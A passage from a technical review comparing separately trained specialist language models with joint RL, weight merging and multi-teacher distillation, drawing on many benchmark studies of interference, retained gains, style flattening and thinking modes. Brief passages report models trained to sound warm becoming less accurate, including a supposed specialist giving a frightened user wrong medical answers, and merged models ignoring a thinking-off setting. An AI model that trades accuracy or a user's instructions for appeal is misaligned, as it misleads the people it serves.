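| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 | 31.5 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 | 45.1 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 | 35.8 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 | 50.7 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 | 48.9 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 | 50.9 |
| All three | 49.8 | 73.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 |

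Training on mathematics and puzzles together cut the code score by 22.6 points, but adding code to the mixture brought it back to 73.6, almost the level of the code specialist. If the gradients conflicted seriously, the three-way mixture would probably have done worse at code. It is more likely that the model lost its coding habits when nothing in the two-way run rewarded them.

The puzzle score fell from 62.0 to about 50 when mathematics was added to the training mixture. Too little training may explain this drop too. The puzzle specialist made 25 passes through its data, whereas runs that included mathematics used the mathematics settings, which specify 12.

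Some of the damage may also come from formatting, since a model that no longer lays out its answers correctly can fail a benchmark even if it can still solve the problems. Training on Countdown alone cut the base model's code average from 67.5 to 29.6, but cut a fine-tuned version's average only from 72.9 to 70.5. In another test, one set of trained weights scored 3.0 or 64.4 on a programming benchmark depending on the prompt template. Formatting may be why *To Mix or To Merge*, whose models all had supervised fine-tuning first, reports so little interference.

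The order of training also matters. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on science alone and got a science score of 38.3. Training on mathematics afterwards lowered the score to 25.4, while training on mathematics first raised it to 40.8. Training on science, then mathematics, then logic gave a logic score of 63.8, while mixing all three gave 95.4, compared with 88.1 for the logic specialist. The mixed model also beat the science specialist by 1.7 points on science but fell 2.3 points short of the mathematics specialist on mathematics. Much of the interference in these experiments therefore comes from training in stages, which is a reason to mix the domains rather than build separate models.

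### Supervised fine-tuning does more harm than RL

The method of training can matter more than the choice of domains. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems. They trained one with RL, rewarding correct answers, and the other with SFT on solutions from a larger model that reasoned at length.

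| Test | Base model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Strict instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Recognising invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

RL on mathematics improved every one of these scores, while SFT on the same problems sharply lowered the last three. CoQA asks a series of questions about a passage, so it tests short, accurate answers more than open conversation. In mathematical answers, RL mostly changed the probabilities of words that mark steps in reasoning, such as "But" and "So", whereas SFT also changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task.

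*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) offers a mathematical reason for the difference. Each training answer $i$ pushes the weights in some direction $s_i$. Suppose that these directions share a common part $\mu$, even across domains, so that $s_i = \mu + e_i$. SFT averages the directions and keeps $\mu$. GRPO multiplies each direction by the answer's advantage, and the advantages in a group add up to zero, so the common part cancels:

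$$\sum_i A_i s_i = \mu \sum_i A_i + \sum_i A_i e_i = \sum_i A_i e_i$$

The remainder of one domain's gradient has little in common with another's, so RL on mathematics should leave conversation largely unaffected. This argument is a weaker explanation of why SFT does harm, because a shared $\mu$ gives two domains' gradients a positive cosine, which is usually taken as a sign that the domains help each other.

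### Damage that the cosine misses

A cosine near zero doesn't rule out interference either. Ding and colleagues measured the cosine during joint training on mathematics, code, factual questions and creative writing, and it stayed near zero throughout between mathematics and factual questions. But when they trained on the same domains in sequence, the stage on factual questions caused most of the decline in mathematics performance.

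Their explanation starts from the change in mathematics loss when later training moves the weights by $\delta$:

$$\Delta L = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top \bar H\, \delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the mathematics loss before the move, and $\bar H$ describes how sharply that loss curves along the way. A model that has finished training on mathematics is near a minimum of this loss, so $g$ is close to zero. The first term, which is the only one the cosine measures, is therefore small. If the loss curves sharply upward in the direction of $\delta$, even a short move makes the model worse at mathematics.

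The damage also seems to be confined to part of the network. Ding and colleagues reversed the later changes in 9.8% of the network's units that looked likely to cause conflict. This recovered 57% of the lost mathematics score and lowered the score on factual questions by only 0.13 points. This result and the short mathematics refresher, which repaired most of the same loss, suggest that a developer can deal with some real interference without keeping separate models.

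### Mathematics and open conversation

The best evidence of conflicting gradients comes from mixing mathematics with chat. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with a checker for mathematics and a reward model for chat. On Llama, the two domains' gradients often conflicted and also differed in size. Changing the mixture's proportions didn't solve the problem, since a Qwen model trained on 90% mathematics and 10% chat still did worse at mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone.

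The researchers then tried *gradient surgery*, an older method that removes the conflicting part of each gradient. When $g_a \cdot g_b$ is negative, it replaces $g_a$ with

$$g_a' = g_a - \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_b\|^2}\, g_b$$

and does the same for $g_b$. In the two-weight example, $(2, 1)$ becomes $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(-1, 1)$ becomes $(-0.6, 1.2)$. The step is then $(0.9, 2.7)$, which raises the mathematics reward by 4.5η instead of 4η and the writing reward by 1.8η instead of η. Cai and colleagues apply this separately to each module of the network, so that a conflict in one place doesn't alter the gradients everywhere else.

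The table gives their results for Qwen. The first row is RLMT, an earlier model that another team trained with RL on open-ended chat.

| Training | Mathematics | Chat (WildBench) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only (RLMT) | 54.8 | 44.7 | 57.2 | 41.7 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 35.7 | 35.4 | 43.9 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 36.0 | 46.8 | 40.1 |
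| Joint RL | 58.9 | 47.1 | 26.2 | 40.7 |
| Joint RL with modular surgery | 60.0 | 48.3 | 59.3 | 44.2 |

Ordinary joint RL scored less than half as much as RLMT on AlpacaEval 2, but it did better on WildBench and scored only a point lower in creative writing. The evidence that mathematics training harmed the model's conversation is therefore mixed. With gradient surgery, the joint model outscored RLMT on all three tests of chat and writing. If that result holds for larger models, separate specialists may be unnecessary even when gradients conflict.

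Training in stages again did more harm, especially on Llama. When mathematics came last, the average for chat and creative writing was −0.1 (WildBench scores can be negative), compared with 31.0 when chat came last. The creative writing score was 28.3 with mathematics last and 38.3 with chat last. Cai and colleagues also found that mathematics training usually concentrates a model's next-token probabilities, while chat training spreads them out. They think this is why a model that learns mathematics first gains less from later chat training, since it has fewer different answers to learn from.

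### Reasoning and fiction

These creative writing scores, and those of Ding and colleagues, are the most direct evidence on whether fiction needs its own model. In both experiments, joint training did about as well at writing as training without mathematics. This may be because creative writing shares few of its most active network units with other domains. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, Ding and colleagues measured its overlap with every other domain at below 0.3, compared with 0.515 between mathematics and factual questions. Writing and mathematics aren't entirely independent, though, since their writing specialist's mathematics score fell from 43.19 to 39.78.

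However, a language model graded the writing in both experiments. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote 2,560 of the reference stories in the training data, scored stories during training, and graded them at the end. A student that learned to match Qwen3-235B's preferences would do well on this test whether or not people enjoyed its stories.

*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) also reports little harm to fiction writing. Models trained to reason more efficiently largely kept their scores on Creative Writing v3, which covers dialogue, pacing, believable characters and overall quality.

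Scores for single stories can miss a loss of variety. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave the openings of human stories to four successive versions of a 32-billion-weight Olmo model and compared its continuations with the originals. They measured how unevenly each story moved from topic to topic, and how much style varied between stories. These are the results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*:

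| Writer | Unevenness of topic changes | Variation in style (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.105 | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 6.03 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.089 | 0.84 |
| After preference tuning | 0.081 | 0.49 |
| After RL with verifiable rewards | 0.081 | 0.52 |

The emotional content changed too. A classifier labelled about 20% of the human sentences as conflict, compared with 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. Human stories from *The New Yorker* and from two collections of less literary fiction had clearly different styles, but the final model continued all three in nearly the same style.

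Almost all the flattening of topics and style came from supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and the final RL stage added almost nothing. A fiction specialist would normally go through the same two stages, so training it separately from mathematics might not make its stories less flat unless the examples and preferences also changed. However, Li and colleagues can't say which training data caused the flattening, and mathematics and code in the earlier stages may have contributed. They also didn't ask readers whether the stories felt flat.

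RL can reduce variety even when it is meant to improve creativity. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, RL on a word-association game improved story writing in models of all three sizes tested. But on a separate test of creative association, a measure of vocabulary variety fell from 0.20 to 0.10 in the smallest model and from 0.16 to 0.11 in the middle one.

Training a model to write more varied text may also help it with mathematics. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) describes tuning an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model for more diverse writing and then training it with RL on mathematics. The diverse model scored 45.9% on the MATH benchmark, while the ordinary version scored 40.9% after the same RL. The diverse model was already five points ahead before RL, and both gained 3.5 points. On a second test, AMC, the diverse model started slightly behind but gained 5.0 points, while the ordinary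 one gained 0.6. This is modest evidence that training on writing transfers to mathematics, a benefit a developer would lose by training the two domains separately.

### Preferences and accuracy

Preference training doesn't generally make a model worse at tasks a program can check, since NVIDIA's preference stage and Yin and colleagues' chat training both raised mathematics scores. The harm tends to appear when an appealing answer is inaccurate or doesn't follow the user's instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues' models, trained to sound warm, became less accurate, and NVIDIA's preference stage made its model worse at following strict instructions.

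*RLMR* (2025) reports the same trade-off in creative writing. Training with only a reward model for writing raised the writing quality score from 6.14 to 6.35 but lowered the score on ComplexBench, a test of following complicated instructions, from 74.78% to 68.42%. Combining the writing reward with a check on the user's constraints avoided most of this drop. For Qwen2.5-32B, a simple weighted sum of the two gave a writing quality score of 7.13, and a more elaborate combination gave 7.93.

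Training separate specialists wouldn't fix this problem, because it comes from the reward itself. A conversation specialist rewarded only for sounding warm would still give a frightened user wrong medical answers.

### Proofs and checking one's own reasoning

None of these experiments tests formal proof. Formal proofs made up 2.4% of the fine-tuning examples in *To Mix or To Merge*, but none of its nine benchmarks includes them. The closest evidence is the paper's test of self-checking. Each model read the reasoning behind its own answers, without the final answers, and judged whether that reasoning was sound enough. The table shows how well these judgements matched the correct answers.

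| Model | Mathematics | Instructions | Code | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 91.8 | 72.3 | 95.7 | 73.4 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics specialist | 93.8 | 64.2 | 93.7 | 56.2 | 77.0 |
| Tool-use specialist | 95.3 | 88.5 | 99.4 | 81.1 | 91.1 |
| Specialists merged with TIES | 93.3 | 79.1 | 95.8 | 61.1 | 82.3 |
| Specialists distilled | 91.2 | 66.5 | 94.7 | 71.4 | 81.0 |
| Joint RL | 86.2 | 27.5 | 76.1 | 42.6 | 58.1 |

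The joint model could still judge when it saw only final answers, scoring 73.9, slightly better than the 71.8 of the model before RL. *To Mix or To Merge* attributes its failure with reasoning to interference between domains. The tool-use specialist did best, perhaps because using tools over several turns had trained it to check each result before going on.

Longer training, as well as interference, could explain the drop. The joint model trained for 1,000 steps and each specialist for only 400, and four of the five specialists had already become slightly worse at this kind of checking. The scoring also counted any reply without a readable verdict as a rejection, so some of the drop may again be a problem of format. Training one specialist for 1,000 steps would help separate these explanations. For a developer interested in proofs, the mathematics column matters most, and there the joint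 model lost only 5.6 points, while the mathematics specialist gained two.

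## What a combined model keeps of its specialists and what it loses

Even when domains interfere little in training, combining their specialists into one model can lose some of what those specialists learned. The most direct comparison of the losses is *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, which Wu and colleagues at Fudan University and Tencent published in August 2026. Besides comparing LoRA with full training, they built three generalists for the same five domains (mathematics, science, code, instruction following and tool use), one by merging the fully trained specialists with task arithmetic at a scale of 0.6, one by distilling them into a student with MOPD, and one by running joint RL on a mixture of the specialists' prompts. They did all of this with Qwen3 models of both 4 and 8 billion weights.

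Merging, distillation and joint RL produced similar averages over eight benchmarks. At 4 billion weights, the merged model averaged 63.7, the distilled model 63.3 and the joint RL model 62.3, while the specialists averaged 63.9 in their own domains. At 8 billion, the joint RL model had the highest average, 54.6, and the distilled model the lowest, 53.2. The differences on single benchmarks were much larger. On AIME 2025, the 8-billion joint RL model scored 45.7 and the distilled model of the same size scored 37.1.

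On IFBench, the smaller starting model scored 30.3, the instruction-following specialist 49.0 and the merged model 41.0, so merging kept

$$\frac{41.0 - 30.3}{49.0 - 30.3} = \frac{10.7}{18.7} = 57\%$$

of the specialist's improvement. Joint RL reached 39.8, or 51%, and MOPD reached 47.3, or 91%. The same calculation for every domain, averaging the two tests where a domain has two, gives these figures:

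| Starting model | Domain | Specialist's gain in points | Merging | Joint RL | MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Mathematics | 4.3 | 168% | 115% | 76% |
| 4B | Science | 5.0 | 124% | 78% | 102% |
| 4B | Code | 4.3 | 117% | 110% | 94% |
| 4B | Instruction following | 12.4 | 62% | 47% | 91% |
| 4B | Tool use | 8.3 | 95% | 89% | 102% |
| 4B | Average | | 113% | 88% | 93% |
| 8B | Mathematics | 22.8 | 112% | 130% | 98% |
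| 8B | Science | 6.5 | 129% | 131% | 95% |
| 8B | Code | 6.5 | 104% | 100% | 98% |
| 8B | Instruction following | 11.3 | 68% | 56% | 99% |
| 8B | Tool use | 6.3 | 78% | 111% | 57% |
| 8B | Average | | 98% | 106% | 89% |

Small differences in score change the percentages a lot where the specialist gained little. Merging's 168% in mathematics, for example, means the merged model scored 2.9 points more than the specialist. The instruction-following results are more reliable, because the specialists gained over 11 points there and the pattern is the same at both model sizes. Merging and joint RL lost about a third to a half of that gain, and MOPD lost almost none. MOPD's one bad result is in tool use at 8 billion weights, where it kept only 57% of the specialist's gain, but that is a loss of just 2.7 points.

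### Why instruction following loses the most

Wu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the directions of the specialists' task vectors. In one middle layer, the cosine between the mathematics and science vectors was 0.022 in the smaller model and 0.051 in the larger one. Between mathematics and code it was about 0.01 in both. Every pair that included instruction following or tool use had a cosine within 0.0023 of zero. Two random directions in a layer with 100 million weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.0001, so the mathematics and science vectors are much more closely aligned than chance would produce. The same grouping appears throughout the network.

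The specialists' test scores show a similar grouping. In the smaller model, training on mathematics raised the science score from 57.2 to 61.8, almost as much as training on science did. Training on science raised the AIME 2026 score from 53.1 to 57.4. Training on instruction following or tool use changed scores in the three reasoning domains by at most 2.0 points.

The geometry also predicts how much of each specialist's change a merge should contain. If the five task vectors have equal lengths, the share of specialist $i$'s change that survives in the merged model is

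$$0.6\,\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(\tau_i, \tau_j)\Big)$$

For instruction following, the cosines are close to zero, so the merged model contains about 60% of the specialist's change. This fits the share of the IFBench gain it kept, which was 57% in the smaller model and 66% in the larger one. But for mathematics in the larger model, the cosines with science and code raise the share only from 60% to about 64%, far too little to explain a retained gain of 112%. The science and code specialists must help with mathematics mostly through changes that the mathematics specialist never made. The cosine seems to indicate which domains help one another, but to explain only a small part of how they do it.

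Joint RL fell short on instruction following simply because it used fewer instruction-following prompts, about 19,400 against the specialist's 38,400. It improved about as much per prompt as the specialist did. The joint run also used fewer mathematics prompts than the mathematics specialist, 25,800 against 38,400, yet at 8 billion weights it beat that specialist at mathematics because training in other domains made up the difference. A larger share of instruction-following prompts would probably recover much of the loss. The joint model in *To Mix or To Merge* beat its instruction-following specialist with nearly the same proportions, so the loss isn't inevitable even with this mixture.

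In one case, training the smaller model on instruction following lowered its tool-use score by 9.8 points, from 63.9 to 54.1, and the damage grew as training went on. The cosine between the instruction-following and tool-use task vectors was almost zero, so it did not reveal this harm. The larger model lost only 0.9 points, so the harm may depend on how well the starting model has learned to use tools.

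The harm to tool use mostly disappeared when the specialists were merged. If their effects on tool use had simply added up, each scaled by 0.6, the merged model would have scored about 63. It scored 71.8, close to the tool-use specialist's 72.2. Perhaps instruction-following training had mainly disturbed the format of the model's tool calls, and the tool-use specialist's changes were enough to restore it. A developer who keeps the specialists separate doesn't get this repair, so a request that needs both precise formatting and a tool would suit neither specialist.

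### What each method costs

Wu and colleagues measured computing time in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one graphics chip running for one hour. The last column compares each method's GPU hours with those used to train the five specialists.

| Method | 4B | 8B | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five specialists, kept separate | 5,220 | 4,670 | 1.00 |
| Specialists, then merging | 5,220 | 4,670 | 1.00 |
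| Joint RL | 3,042 | 3,138 | 0.58 to 0.67 |
| Specialists, then MOPD | 5,960 | 5,569 | 1.14 to 1.19 |

For a developer starting from nothing, joint RL takes the fewest GPU hours. That changes once the specialists exist, because merging them takes minutes and distilling them takes 741 or 899 GPU hours. For the smaller model, retraining only the instruction-following specialist takes 412 hours, and distilling all five specialists again brings the total to 1,153, while repeating the joint run takes 3,042. Distillation might need fewer hours than this, since the student made at least 70% of its total gain in the first third of the run.

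Merging involves the easily overlooked work of choosing a recipe. At 8 billion weights, a plain average of the specialists scored 43.9, TIES 49.0, task arithmetic 53.7 and DARE with task arithmetic 54.2. On the overall average, plain averaging kept 16% of the specialists' gain and the best recipe kept 103%, so the choice of recipe mattered far more than the choice between merging, joint RL and distillation. Plain averaging did badly because it keeps only a fifth of each task vector. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* cites another experiment in which a uniform merge of text specialists closed less than half of the gap.

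Merging may also have had a slight advantage in this comparison because Wu and colleagues tried different scales on the same benchmarks they used for the final scores. The merged model's results may therefore be a little better than a developer would get on new tests.

### One attempt and 32 attempts

A higher score can mean that a model solves problems it could never solve before, or that it finds the same solutions more often. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

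$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem with probability $p = 0.1$ on each attempt trails one with $p = 0.3$ by 20 percentage points after one attempt. After 32 independent attempts, the first has a 97% chance of having solved the problem and the second nearly 100%, a gap of about 3 points.

Wu and colleagues ran this test on the two AIME competitions with the smaller model. With one attempt per problem, the specialist and the three generalists scored 4.5 to 6.9 points higher than the starting model. The generalists' advantage shrank with every extra attempt, and after 32 attempts none was distinguishable from the starting model. RL and the three ways of combining its results made correct solutions more frequent without extending the range of problems the model could solve.

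How much this matters depends on whether a program can check the answers. For a formal proof, a developer could run the starting model 32 times and keep any attempt that the proof assistant accepts, though this takes 32 times as much computation per request. The worried friend who writes about a test result gets one reply, and no program can pick the best of 32. So in conversation, a better first answer is worth having even if the starting model could already have produced a good one by luck.

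Wu and colleagues also tested the smaller generalists outside the five domains, on factual questions and on reasoning over sets of documents totalling about 100,000 tokens. Neither task had been part of the training, but none of the three models scored lower than the starting model on either test.

### Why Xiaomi found a clearer win for distillation

MOPD beat every other method in Xiaomi's controlled test, but here it came second once and last once. Ma and colleagues' normalised scores are directly comparable with the averages above.

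| Experiment | MOPD | Joint RL | Task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 30B, three domains | 94% | 88% | 86% |
| Wu and colleagues, 4B, five domains | 93% | 88% | 113% |
| Wu and colleagues, 8B, five domains | 89% | 106% | 98% |

MOPD did about equally well in all three experiments, while the competing methods' results varied. The choice of domains probably explains most of that variation. Ma and colleagues combined mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, so mathematics had no science or competition-code specialist to help it, and merging kept only 73% of their mathematics gain. Wu and colleagues used three reasoning domains that helped one another, and merging and joint RL can both use that help to score above the specialists. MOPD mostly can't, because on mathematics prompts it trains the student to match the mathematics specialist and makes no use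 of the science specialist.

Wu and colleagues' results on instruction following and tool use, the two domains that got no such help, support this explanation. Averaged over both domains and both model sizes, MOPD kept 87% of the gain, while merging and joint RL each kept 76%. Both teams therefore found that distillation keeps more of the gain when the domains are unrelated.

The amount of training explains another part of the difference. Ma and colleagues' joint run used roughly as many answers in each domain as that domain's specialist had, and it kept 91% of the instruction-following gain. Wu and colleagues' joint RL run gave instruction following half as much training as its specialist had received, and it kept about half of the gain.

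It is harder to explain why merging kept all of the instruction-following gain in Xiaomi's test but less than 70% of it in the other. Having fewer specialists may have helped. Adding five perpendicular task vectors of equal length at a scale of 0.6 moves the model 1.34 times as far as one specialist moved. With three specialists, a scale of 0.77 moves it the same distance, so the merge can keep 77% of each change instead of 60%. But Ma and colleagues don't report their scale, so this is a guess. Their starting model had also been fine-tuned on similar instructions and already scored 42.7 on IFBench, compared with 30.3 and 25.9 for the two models that Wu and colleagues started from.

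Neither model size nor training length is a good explanation for why merging worked less well at Xiaomi. Larger models tend to merge better in other studies, and Xiaomi's was the largest of the three. Its mathematics and instruction-following specialists each trained on about 175,000 answers, against 614,400 for each of Wu and colleagues' specialists. Longer training usually moves specialists further apart and makes them harder to merge, so Xiaomi's shorter training should have helped its merge. Chance may have played a part. The merged model's shortfall in mathematics came entirely from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, and it scored slightly higher than the specialist on AIME 2026.

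Later papers report results in the same range for plain MOPD and propose ways to improve it. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), plain MOPD kept 84% of the specialists' gain in one setting and 87% in another, and a version that adjusts the share of each domain during training reached 119.5%. *P²-MOPD* (2026) identifies one reason for the losses: the student's weights hardly move in the direction of the specialist that it is furthest behind. It therefore builds a merge into the distillation, so that training adjusts both the student's own weights and how much of each task vector to include.

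Other teams use the methods one after another. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026) describes starting from a task-arithmetic merge and then distilling, with a stronger signal in domains where a checker finds that the student still trails its specialist. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) runs joint RL after distillation. In joint RL from the usual starting point, the model has to both learn every domain and improve its reasoning from one sparse reward. If distillation has already combined the skills, RL only has to improve them, and the model is no longer limited to its specialists' performance.

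### Merging across more models and sizes

Two starting models are too few to show when merging works. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 40 specialists from eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The specialists covered instruction following, mathematics, code, safety and understanding of several languages. The table gives the merged model's score as a percentage of the specialists' scores, first for task arithmetic and then for whichever method did best.

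| Model | Pretrained, task arithmetic | Pretrained, best method | Instruction-tuned, task arithmetic | Instruction-tuned, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B | 70.3 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 72.9 | 80.7 | 93.9 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 84.8 | 91.7 | 90.0 | 95.2 |
| Gemma-2, 9B | 91.1 | 92.7 | 104.6 | 106.5 |

He et al. conclude that merging works better on larger models and on instruction-tuned models. They suggest that small models have too little capacity for five sets of changes, and that specialists stay closer together when they share more training.

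Like Cohere's figure for Command A, these are percentages of the specialists' full scores, not of the gains from their specialist training. An instruction-tuned model can already do much of what the specialists do, so even a merge that kept none of their training would get a high percentage. This accounts for part of the apparent advantage of instruction-tuned models.

For Llama-3.1, only the two versions of Localize-and-Stitch recovered over 90%, although He and colleagues say that merging consistently does so on the larger pretrained models. The other seven methods recovered 79% to 85%. Localize-and-Stitch finds the weights that matter most for each specialist's task and adds only their changes to the starting model.

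Joint fine-tuning on all five domains generally gave better results in those domains than merging did, but it did more damage to the starting model's other abilities, such as answering factual questions and translating French. Scaling down the specialists' changes when merging, or merging only the most important ones, keeps the model close to its starting point. This protects its existing abilities but limits how much it gains from the specialists.

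*Multi-task Code LLMs* (Zhu, Pavuluri and colleagues, 2026) compared merging with joint fine-tuning on two tasks, writing a program from a description and summarising a program in words. It used two families of coding models at two sizes and four merging methods. The table shows the average percentage change from the specialists' scores. The last column averages the four merges.

| Model | Joint fine-tuning | Best merge | Average merge |
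|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | −1.89 | −2.75 | −6.32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | −1.26 | −7.11 | −13.09 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | −0.17 | −0.01 | −2.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | −2.57 | −2.08 | −3.50 |

Zhu and colleagues recommend joint fine-tuning for small models and merging for larger ones. The advice for small models is well supported, but the advice for larger ones rests on the best of four merges beating joint fine-tuning by 0.16 and 0.49 percentage points, and a developer doesn't know in advance which merge will be best. DELLA, a relative of DARE that takes the size of each change into account when deciding what to drop, was the best merge for the larger Qwen model and the worst for the other three models. It is safer to conclude that merging catches up with joint fine-tuning as models grow.

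Zhu and colleagues also measured the correlation between the two specialists' weight changes and found that it was higher in the small models. They take a high correlation as a sign of interference, because both tasks are changing the same weights. Wu and colleagues take a similar measurement as a sign that two domains help each other. The second interpretation makes more sense for a plain average, which keeps a change in full if both specialists made it. The small models probably merged badly for another reason, such as their limited capacity.

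Merging many specialists can also do harm through changes that are small in each one. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Essential Subspace Merging for Multi-Task Learning*, found that a specialist's training changes a layer's outputs mainly in a few directions and only slightly in the others. Removing the small changes hardly hurts the specialist. But adding the small changes from 19 other specialists to one model substantially lowered its performance, even when they carried as little as 0.1% of each specialist's total effect. The paper's method therefore removes the small changes before merging.

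If merging loses too much, a developer can also keep more of each specialist for little extra storage. *UNITE* (Tao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines four specialists that handle images and text, one of which follows directions through buildings. Like BAR, it keeps a separate feed-forward module from each specialist, but it stores the modules as a shared set of weights plus about one bit per weight for each specialist's differences. The specialist in following directions succeeded on 57.5% of its routes, the best of six merges on 55.2%, and UNITE's combined model on 59.6%. The combined model takes up 20.3 GB, compared with 17.5 GB for a merge and 70.1 GB for four separate models. On 22 other benchmarks, however, it kept about as much of the specialists' performance on average as the merges did.

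### Whether thinking and non-thinking modes stay distinct

Combining specialists can blur a distinction between them even if no skill disappears. Many models can either answer at once or reason at length first, and the user or the software chooses the mode. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, fine-tuned one specialist on each mode and merged them in different proportions. With most proportions, the merged model effectively had only the mode of the specialist with the larger share, and it wrote long or short answers accordingly, even when prompted for the other mode.

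This is unsurprising given how the specialists were trained. Training a specialist only on short answers doesn't teach it to associate them with a particular instruction. It becomes brief on every prompt and the other specialist becomes long-winded on every prompt, so nothing in their average would make the length depend on the prompt.

Kim and colleagues got much better results by training each specialist on a mixture, with 70% of the examples from its own mode and 30% from the other. Every specialist then practises telling the modes apart. The mixture also limits how far a merge can tilt. To a first approximation, if the thinking specialist has a share $\alpha$ of the merge, the result resembles a model whose training data contained a share

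$$0.7\alpha + 0.3(1 - \alpha) = 0.3 + 0.4\alpha$$

of thinking examples. This stays between 30% and 70% for every choice of $\alpha$, whereas pure specialists can push it all the way to 0 or 100%.

The same remedy worked for mathematics and code. As the share of a pure code specialist in a merge grew, the merged model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from about 85 to below 50. When the specialists were instead trained on 70/30 mixtures, both skills stayed strong over a wide range of merge proportions.

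The full method, Mixture-Trained Merging, repeats the process in rounds:

1. Train one specialist per domain from the current model. In the first round each uses only its own domain's data.
2. Test many different merges of these specialists.
3. Make the merge with the best average score the starting model for the next round.
4. For each domain, find the merge that does best in it without losing too much elsewhere, and use its proportions to set that specialist's next data mixture.

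Kim and colleagues report that this took 70% to 75% as much training as the ordinary specialists did. With a 7-billion-weight Olmo model, the method kept the two modes distinct and gave shorter quick answers than a model trained on both kinds of example together. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether specialists trained with RL need the same treatment. The method also gives up some of the independence that makes merging attractive, because each team needs the other teams' data.

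Merged RL specialists can also lose the distinction between thinking and non-thinking modes. Wu and colleagues ran their 8-billion-weight model with thinking turned off, and their specialists followed the setting. As they raised the scale of the merge from 0.3 to 1.0, the average reply grew from 2,042 tokens to 7,334, and the share of replies in which the model wrote out its reasoning anyway rose from almost none to about 66%. Accuracy rose too, so tuning the merge for accuracy alone would have favoured a model that often ignored the setting. Wu and colleagues chose 0.6 to avoid this, but the merged model still wrote longer replies than the specialists, and some of its lead in mathematics may come from the extra length.

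### What happens to style and tone

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested fiction or open conversation, so their scores don't show whether a combined model still uses a tone that suits the task. A model could keep 95% of every gain and still answer a worried friend as if writing a proof. Reassuring remarks in an actual proof might not lower its score either, as long as the final answer was correct.

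The experiments on thinking modes give some reason to expect that merging will spread a specialist's tone to other answers. Like a thinking mode, a tone suits only some requests. A conversation specialist trained only on conversation doesn't need to learn when to be warm, so its task vector may make every answer a little warmer. Cohere's experience also suggests this, since small differences in style and formatting between its experts were enough to damage a merge.

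MOPD should do better in principle, because the student trains on proofs and conversations in the same run, with a different specialist scoring each, so it can learn to be exact in proofs and warm in conversations. The specialists also score greetings and hedges, which a mathematics checker ignores. But MiMo-V2-Flash got worse at creative writing during distillation, so the advantage isn't guaranteed. A developer could test this by showing readers unlabelled replies from a specialist and from the combined model, and asking which they prefer and whether they can tell the two apart.

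Translation is the closest measured example of specialists that have to write differently. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model to translate between English and four Indian languages (Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu). Four specialists translated into English, and four translated from English, each into a different Indian language. The table gives average BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

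| Model | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| Each specialist on its own language | 32.6 | 18.2 |
| Best merge of the four specialists | 22.1 | 3.6 |
| One model fine-tuned on all four languages | 17.9 | 11.2 |

When the specialists all wrote English, the best merge kept 52% of their gain, compared with 32% for joint fine-tuning. When they wrote different languages, merging kept only 8% and joint fine-tuning kept 56%. Each specialist that translated out of English scored below 1 on the other three languages, probably because it wrote its own target language whatever the prompt asked for. The merged model had to choose among four output languages, which no specialist had needed to do.

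Two tones of English are much more alike than Hindi and Tamil, so a merge of a proof specialist and a fiction specialist shouldn't fail this badly. Gain and colleagues also found that the specialists used largely the same neurons, but training had reshaped the upper layers, which prepare the output, in incompatible ways. Restoring the upper layers of the specialist for the requested language improved the translations. If the same is true of writing styles, a developer might be able to merge most of the network and keep separate upper layers for each kind of writing, with a router to choose between them.

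## What many specialised variants cost in safety

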